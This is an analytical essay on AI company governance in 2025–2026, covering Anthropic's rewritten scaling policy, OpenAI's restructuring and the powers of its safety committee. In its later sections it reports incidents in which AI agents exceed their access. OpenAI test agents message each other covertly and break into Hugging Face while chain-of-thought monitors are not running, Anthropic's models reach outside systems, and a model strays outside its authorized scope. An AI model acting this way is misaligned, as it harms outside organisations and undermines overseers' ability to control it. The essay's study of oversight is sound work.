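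### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

If AI could significantly help an expert team build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon far deadlier than the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have to make a strong argument that its model will not make such a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require security good enough to defeat most well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding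 to such threats.

The new version still includes a promise to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

1. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

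2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A model that could help build weapons but not speed up AI research to this degree would not trigger either promise. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations exists.

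Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees therefore had a right to give their views but no veto. Changing the policy, unlike changing the Trust's own powers, required no special majority of directors. In February, directors chosen by the Trust did not yet hold a majority of the board. A board with more of them might still have approved the rewrite, since the Trust's purpose includes profit as well as the mission. The policy's public change log contains the company's reasons but no statement from the trustees.

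Later revisions expanded the Trust's role somewhat. Since April 29, 2026, the trustees have been able to order an outside review of a risk assessment, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. It must also brief them regularly. These powers are useful, but they depend on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company revised four times between April 2 and July 8. The board can remove the powers through the same procedure that created them.

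### Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps

Version 3 replaces the old pledge mainly with two kinds of publication. One is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months to cover all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. The report describes the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the test results and the safeguards. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge a serious risk even if it believes competitors' models make its own contribution small.

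Anthropic's Risk Reports must include more than an ordinary system card, which can list test results without stating how dangerous the company thinks its model is. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of what has changed.

After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead, they promptly send their decision to the board and the Trust. The 2025 policy required them to do this before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, but the new procedure does not include that condition. The board and the Trust must both give approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks from rivals.

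Outside reviewers receive an almost complete version of the report and publish their opinion of it. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend on similar companies for their living. The policy requires a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic requests the review within 30 days, so it may arrive after the board and the Trust have finished their own reviews. The company calls the practice an experiment and says it is working toward earlier and more frequent reviews.

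Since July 2026 Anthropic has also had to disclose each omission from the public version of the report. At the same time, it narrowed access to the complete report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other regular staff receive a version with few omissions. Two hundred informed employees are still a considerable check, because a false statement in the public version would be hard to hide from all of them and the policy protects those who report violations.

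A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving security, safeguards, the alignment of models with human intentions, and public policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and says they are "not hard commitments". It publishes its progress and says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them. Anthropic hopes that a public deadline will help safety teams win staff and money from colleagues with commercial priorities.

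In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping user data differently could improve its safeguards. The company could have met both without making its models safer. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be more informative. But Anthropic still chooses the standard and judges its own performance, as a benefit corporation does in its statement to shareholders.

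### Whether Anthropic was right to change it

Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An example with invented numbers shows when one developer's pause would increase the total risk. Suppose five developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 5. If one pauses and the others stay the same, the total falls to 4. But suppose its research and example had been making the other four safer. If each rival's contribution rises to 1.3 points without them, the total is 5.2, higher than before the pause. If each rises only to 1.1, the total is 4.4. The pause increases the total risk only if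 each rival's contribution rises above 1.25 points.

Anthropic would therefore have to make each rival much safer just by staying at the frontier. That is possible, since many companies copied its first framework. But its presence may also push rivals to go faster, in which case the simple calculation understates how much a pause would help. A company that earns billions from staying in the race would also find it hard to estimate these effects impartially.

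The critics' complaint is partly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause pledge, for instance, cannot take back years of work. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, and people may reasonably give Anthropic's next promise less weight.

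Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, went further. He said that companies that had once tied releases to adequate safety measures now planned to go ahead even when it was demonstrably unsafe. This overstates Anthropic's policy, because the company must still explain why the benefits justify the risks, and it remains free to stop. He is right, though, that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in most of the cases where it once did.

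GovAI defends the change with some reservations. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, and says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. Honesty does help governments, which might delay regulation if they believed companies would stop themselves. Still, a pledge can be useful even if the company might break it. Before the change, an employee who wanted to delay a model could point to a written rule, and colleagues who disagreed had to justify breaking it. Now the employee has to persuade them on the merits each time.

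### Clauses about careless rivals

The 2025 footnote already gave Anthropic a way to deal with competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar clause, which applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
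| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released such a system | Announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whenever neither promise of delay applies | Publish its reasoning in a Risk Report, and get board and Trust approval if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |

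Because the two 2025 clauses were exceptions to a rule, a company that did not know how careful its rivals were could not show that an exception applied and had to keep its safeguards. Anthropic's new policy allows such a company to proceed, because delay now requires clear evidence about competitors. Developers keep much of their safety work secret, so this reversal may affect more decisions than any change in the stated goals.

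OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a restraint that Anthropic's footnote lacked, but it restrains little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a competitor releases a comparable model with 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still satisfy this condition, and other developers with the same clause could follow. The industry's standards would then fall toward those of the least careful company, which is the outcome Anthropic fears from a pause. The condition on overall risk might prevent such a drop, but OpenAI would also judge whether it had met that condition.

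A policy can also lose force because nobody updates it. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year but had left it unchanged for 17 months. OpenAI had postponed the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update, due before any model reached that level. It then rated its model Astra critical for cyberattacks before writing that update. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework and adopt new safeguards. The campaign argues that a plan the company completes only after a serious incident has failed at its main purpose. That seems fair, although OpenAI applied extra protections to Astra in the meantime.

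### Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026

A few months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic still halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 31, 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These environments are practice tasks in which a model tries different actions and is rewarded for succeeding. According to Not For Private Gain, the public had also learned that summer that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the company accidentally ran them without proper isolation.

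The pause shows that Anthropic's managers will still give up some progress for safety after the rewrite of its policy, even without a rule that forces them to. This is consistent with the company's April clarification that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its policy did not cover.

It is much weaker evidence about whether the old pledge was unnecessary, because that pledge probably would not have applied. The 2025 policy required a pause if a model crossed a capability threshold without the safeguards in place. It had no such threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed only as a subject for further study. The access to outside systems also came from badly isolated tests.

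Anthropic also had less to lose from this pause than from the kind its pledge was written for. The pause covered only part of the company's training and lasted weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its own training the same summer, so Anthropic was at less risk of falling behind than if it had stopped alone. A company that cared only about money might have done the same, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and frightened customers. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic's managers are equally likely to be deeply committed to safety or mainly commercial. If committed managers would pause after such incidents 90 percent of the time and commercial ones 60 percent, a pause should raise the observer's estimate of the probability that the managers are committed from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

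It would be far more informative if a company withheld a finished, profitable model for months while rivals were close behind and no public incident explained the delay. If committed managers would do this half the time and commercial ones one time in twenty, the same observer should become about 91 percent confident that the managers are committed.

The old pledge was meant partly for situations in which even committed managers may leave or change their minds under pressure. It also gave outsiders a condition to check, since training could resume only once a stated security standard was in place. In August 2026, Anthropic's managers could choose when to restart training, and the company's policy set no condition they had to meet first.

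## OpenAI's restructuring and the terms set by two attorneys general

Anthropic's board could rewrite the company's safety policy without any outsider's consent. OpenAI had less freedom when it set out to change its corporate structure in 2024, because a nonprofit controlled the business and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervised the nonprofit. They examined the plan for about a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version in return for written terms, including a nonprofit committee's right to stop a release.

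### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors had made large sums conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. The Fletcher School reports that $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit company. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reports in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that the Japanese group SoftBank later invested $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead.

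OpenAI (2024) published its plan that December. The business would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations". The nonprofit would receive some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional equity. It also complained, accurately, that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, though OpenAI had designed the structure to put the mission ahead of those interests.

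Former employees objected to the plan. Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, worried that having a rich nonprofit alongside it would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", The Decoder reported. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left for Anthropic, thought the plan replaced OpenAI's mission with much less ambitious charity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent to both attorneys general in April 2025, turned this complaint into a legal argument. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one way to do that. The campaign argued that control over how OpenAI develops AGI mattered so much to this purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. On this view, even a very large endowment for hospitals and schools would not make up for losing that control.

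### Why two states had a say

State attorneys general protect charities' assets because directors hold those assets for a public purpose, and the intended beneficiaries may not know if the directors misuse them. A business, by contrast, can usually reorganize without a state official's approval. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 and later registered with California under its charity supervision law, as the filings in OpenAI (2017) show. California's law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

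OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business and had a right to the profits above the investors' cap. If its directors gave these up for too little, or in exchange for something unrelated to the mission, an attorney general could ask a court to stop them. The investors' conditions probably strengthened the states' position, since even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have delayed the deal and put billions of dollars at risk.

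Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. She hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

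The attorneys general also had their own authority to protect. They supervise nonprofits but have no comparable role over public benefit corporations. If the nonprofit had given up control, they could still have examined its grants to schools but would have lost nearly all oversight of how OpenAI built AI.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The business would still become a PBC and drop its profit cap, but the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors.

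The new plan changed less than the headlines suggested. The old operating agreement had put the mission ahead of profit, but PBC directors would only have to balance the two. Lovely pointed out that a nonprofit's power to dismiss directors would not change their legal duties while they were in office. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed".

OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had refused to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. If that is true, it is some of the best evidence that the old structure constrained OpenAI, since investors who thought it meaningless would have had no reason to refuse because of it. But the lawyers had an interest in saying so, because they were arguing for a change of structure,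 and Bloomberg had earlier reported that investors wanted to buy more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling.

In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain suggested writing the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI partly adopted this idea in September, when its chairman announced that the PBC's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions and that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the attorneys general to reject the deal even with a stake that large, arguing that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. The attorneys general settled with OpenAI in late October.

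### How the Safety and Security Committee began

The nonprofit's board had created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. At first the committee could only advise the full board, and it had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Altman and five employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work.

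OpenAI's board made its safety committee more independent in September 2024. Sam Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The new committee included no OpenAI employees.

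OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the SSC had this authority and did not mention the full board. A committee that can act alone is much stronger than one that needs the board's agreement. The directors defined the SSC's powers in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

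### What the agreements require

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a six-page contract between California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's statement of no objection contains nearly the same terms, and the two documents together make up the restructuring agreements.

The Foundation controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N rights.

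Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote under the company's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains, but they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft with about 27 percent, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47 percent. If every share has one vote, the others would need about nine-tenths of their combined 74 percent to reach two-thirds without the Foundation, so they would need Microsoft's votes. They could use this power to remove a director for being cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

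The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". If a three-month delay would cost $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the loss to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors may not. They could still argue that the sales would pay for research that benefits humanity, but they would have to explain how that $2 billion would help humanity more than the delay would.

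Neither the memorandum nor the published Delaware terms define "safety and security". Suppose the company moves half of its safety researchers' computing power to paying customers. If this is a safety decision, directors must consider only the mission, and the SSC has a say. If it is a budget decision, they can balance the mission against profit, and the SSC may never hear of it. The public documents do not specify who decides which it is. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other subjects on which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

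The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. A separate paragraph confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

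If a release needs the SSC's approval, managers have a strong reason to give the committee what it asks for, because they cannot go ahead without its consent. If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead unless it objects in time, and managers who want to avoid trouble may prefer to give it little information and to give it late. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about which power the SSC has in practice. The contract should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

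As chair, Kolter cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all meetings of its board and committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives the information directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights let him learn what managers tell the board, but they don't help him if managers withhold something from the board too.

Another term partly corrects this. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this term to get its own engineers and run its own tests, if the Foundation's board backs the request. The agreements set no minimum budget or number of staff.

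In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements give the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who serves only on its board. They do not stop the SSC's other members from serving on both boards. Directors with both roles must take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's chief compliance officer. The mission-only rule reduces the legal conflict for safety decisions, since both boards then have the same duty. It can do little about the personal conflict, because a director who has just approved an ambitious sales target may find it awkward to block the product.

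The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its "progress toward its mission", a stricter requirement than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations. The memorandum does not require the report to mention halted releases, disagreements or accidents, and a company asked to demonstrate progress can easily leave them out.

California must also receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The same notice is required before either headquarters moves out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these changes, but this provision does not cover hiring experts to examine a model. California must also receive advance notice of any material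 change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days.

These terms give California time to object in court but do not require its consent. The Foundation's board may even give up all of the Foundation's Class N stock. Most of the directors who would vote on this also run the company, so the threat of a lawsuit is an important protection.

### One release, step by step

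Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in two weeks. Tests show it is very good at finding software flaws, but managers conclude that it falls just short of the level at which the Preparedness Framework would require stronger safeguards. Members of the SSC are not convinced.

Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so it could hear doubts that the leaders left out. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many days before a release the briefing must happen or whether the committee sees the raw results. It is also unclear who decides which releases count as major. A label like the one that exempted GPT-4.1 from a separate system card might also exempt a model from the briefing.

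If the SSC is worried, it could require more tests, limit the release to trusted customers or halt it. Managers could not defeat the order by showing that the model was below the threshold. No public document explains how many members must agree, whether they must give reasons or how long an order lasts. The SSC oversees "model development" as well as deployment, but the memorandum explicitly lets it halt only releases. The unpublished contract may determine whether the committee could also stop a training run or stop employees from using the model inside the company.

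Managers who disagree might take their case to the Foundation's full board. The public documents do not specify whether this board, which created the SSC, may overrule it on a single release. Five of the eight directors would be a majority, even without Kolter. The directors would owe their duty to the mission when they voted. The attorney general would have to be told before they permanently reduced the SSC's powers, but reversing one order might not count as a change to the SSC's authority.

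If managers released the model against a valid order, the Foundation could remove the company's directors and appoint others who would dismiss the chief executive. The events of 2023 suggest that this could be hard. The Foundation could also sue the company for breach of contract and ask a judge for an emergency order. In either case, it would have to act against a company that most of its directors help to run.

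Bonta could sue the Foundation in San Francisco's Superior Court, where both sides have agreed to settle disputes under the memorandum. The company is not a party to the memorandum, so he might have to seek an order making the Foundation use its powers over the company. He also kept all his ordinary powers over charities. Jennings could go to court too, and she said after the deal that her office was "not shy" about doing so. Members of the public have no right to sue under the memorandum.

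An attorney general would first have to find out, and the agreements do not require OpenAI to report each order the SSC makes. The company's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. In this example, the model could be on sale for more than two months before the next scheduled meeting, though a worried employee or committee member could tell the state sooner.

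The attorneys general would have a harder case if the SSC approved the model and it then caused serious harm. The Not For Private Gain campaign believes they could in principle intervene if the committee had approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would need evidence of those reasons, so the campaign wants the SSC to record its reasoning when it makes each important decision.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and what it gained

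In the negotiations, Jennings sought to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment, including access to OpenAI's technology. She said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI's chairman wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general, and that the changes had made it better.

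In November 2025 the campaigners called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but noted that the nonprofit had kept its critical responsibility for safety decisions. These judgments are consistent, because the result looks better than the first plan but worse than OpenAI's previous structure.

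| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes first | All decisions | None, only a duty to balance | Safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control | Direct control of the business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors, and its SSC must approve safety decisions |
| The nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
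| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No role for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit |
| State oversight | The nonprofit's control of the whole business | Almost none over AI | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the written terms |

The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, but it would appoint every director even if its stake fell to 5 percent, as long as it kept its Class N stock. Fortune (2026) described the Foundation as having ceded 74 percent of its control, but that figure is the share of the company that others own. In the same article, the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim said that changes to OpenAI's mission statement signalled that profits now ranked above product safety, but the company's charter requires safety to rank above profits in decisions the agreements classify as safety and security.

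It is hard to tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving up the profit cap, because OpenAI has not disclosed the current caps or the full terms of the warrant. The warrant gives the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. Removing the cap also lets investors gain more if a risky bet on a very powerful system succeeds.

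Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favor speed. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a more immediate incentive. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion on paper, money it could otherwise spend on curing diseases. The mission-only rule forbids SSC members to consider stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a member could easily think of the $2.6 billion as medical research, which seems much closer to the mission. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit was due every dollar above the cap.

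The OpenAI Charter survived the restructuring, including its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. The company must publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain does not think it legally binds the company.

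The attorneys general could already supervise the nonprofit before 2025, but the agreements gave them specific terms to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. If the company publishes no annual report or the Foundation fails to find a second separate director, a judge can see the breach without weighing anyone's motives. It would be far harder to prove that a director who approved a release was secretly thinking about revenue. The agreements are therefore easier to enforce on procedure than on the safety decisions they were meant to protect, especially while the SSC's contract remains secret.

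The attorneys general also had the most bargaining power before they agreed. Like DeepMind's founders before the sale to Google, they could withhold something the other side badly needed. They now have to monitor OpenAI and be willing to sue to enforce the terms, and their successors may care less about AI. The memorandum has no end date, but a future attorney general and the Foundation could end it by written agreement, which is the kind of negotiated release that Schelling warned about.

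## The OpenAI safety committee's first year with a right to stop releases

Under the agreements of October 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but nobody has to tell the public when it does. The first evidence that it had used its authority came on May 12, 2026, when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for more data before its final review, which had also caused delays. The campaign Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript and notes that Kolter described no pushback from the company.

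### Kolter's testimony and the verdict

Kolter said under oath that OpenAI had released some models later because its safety committee asked for a delay. Anthropic has published nothing comparable about its Trust.

The agreements left open whether managers need the SSC's approval before a release or may go ahead unless it objects in time. His testimony offers some evidence that they need approval. If requests for data held models up, managers were apparently waiting for the committee to finish its review.

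Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders still lack details of when and why the committee acted. They also do not know which models it held back, or for how long. The SSC has had some authority to delay releases since September 2024, so one or both of the formal requests may have come before the restructuring.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily afford. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $150 million a week. Holding it for five days to finish a test would cost about $107 million in sales, and holding it for three months would cost nearly $2 billion. Managers might accept the first delay without complaint and fight the second. Kolter also spoke of requests, and if managers agreed to each one, nobody has yet found out what happens when they refuse.

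Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion, and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether that structure makes OpenAI safer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," ABC7 News reported. The jurors could decide Musk's claims about the charitable mission without assessing how well the SSC had used its powers.

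### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI researchers later said that agents meant to work separately had been exchanging messages since May 12, the day Kolter testified.

Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own reports and the press. Employees had several chances to raise the alarm.

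| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI notices agents communicating but does not understand the significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
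| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. It has software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

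Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told the SSC about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed what else the SSC did. If the committee heard about the June activity and let the tests continue, its members judged poorly. If it heard nothing, it had no chance to use its legal powers in those weeks, much like the old board director who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and so could not use the board's power to stop it.

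In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers have information that the board lacks. OpenAI's managers may have lacked it too, because the employees who saw the warning signs did not recognize them. If so, better briefings from managers would have helped the SSC very little. The committee would have needed its own engineers, or a rule that certain events be reported to it automatically. For instance, OpenAI could require staff to report any sign of unauthorized internet access to the SSC within 24 hours, without first having to decide how serious it is.

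A right to stop releases also comes too late to prevent this kind of accident. The agents caused the damage during testing, and OpenAI had not released at least one of the models involved.

### Who made the decisions that followed

OpenAI's procedure starts with its managers. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company evaluates risks and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's update for the 2025 Paris summit. Under the Preparedness Framework, this group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The SSC oversees major releases.

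After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training. Part of the work resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI added further restrictions in August, when tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have advanced cyber capabilities. Published accounts attribute these decisions to the company and mention no order from the SSC. The committee may have pressed for them in private, but managers also had their own strong reasons to stop, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement.

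The restrictions on Astra probably slowed OpenAI's research less than they slowed Astra. In the following week the company gave Astra-class models about 59 percent less computing capacity and its other models about 17 percent more, which offset most of the cut. If Astra-class models had been using a quarter of OpenAI's chips, the cut would have freed nearly 15 percent of all its chips and the other models would have taken up nearly 13 percent, so total use would have fallen by only about 2 percent. The same could happen after an SSC veto, because managers can move the chips and researchers to the next model.

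The Preparedness Framework only partly settled what OpenAI should do about Astra. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework calls for further development to stop once a model reaches the "critical" level in cyber, biological and chemical, or AI research capabilities. The safeguards for that level had not been written, so the framework set no standard for resuming. OpenAI chose measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption, and judged for itself whether they were sufficient. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, and by early September it had rated Astra critical. It began releasing the model to selected customers on September 3, AFP reported. OpenAI might argue that the rule to stop applies only until suitable safeguards exist and that the new ones qualified, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check this against.

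Astra was plainly a major release, so the SSC should have reviewed it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee attached conditions or how its members voted. They had at least one difficult question to consider, which was how well Astra could be monitored. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumor that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, lends this some support. It mentions that Korbak had investigated "the drop in CoT [chain-of-thought] monitorability in Astra-class models". This suggests that people at OpenAI knew their models had become harder to monitor, in the same year that unmonitored agents attacked another company. The letter does not confirm the rumored cause.

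The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had also failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of its models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. Late that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. It is unclear whether managers or the SSC made that decision. The framework's rule on critical capabilities concerns what a model can do, so it might not apply to a model that exceeds its instructions. The restructuring agreements still let the SSC halt such a release, even if OpenAI's own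 thresholds would allow it.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided, as far as outsiders know | Whether the Preparedness Framework had set the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses after the July attack | The company | An accident prompted them, not a capability threshold |
| Critical rating for Astra | The company, whose Safety Advisory Group assesses thresholds | Yes for the rating, no for the safeguards it required |
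| Release of Astra | The company, presumably after SSC review | No, because the safeguards for a critical model were still unwritten |
| September training pause | The company | OpenAI cites safety and security work, not a threshold |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Probably not |

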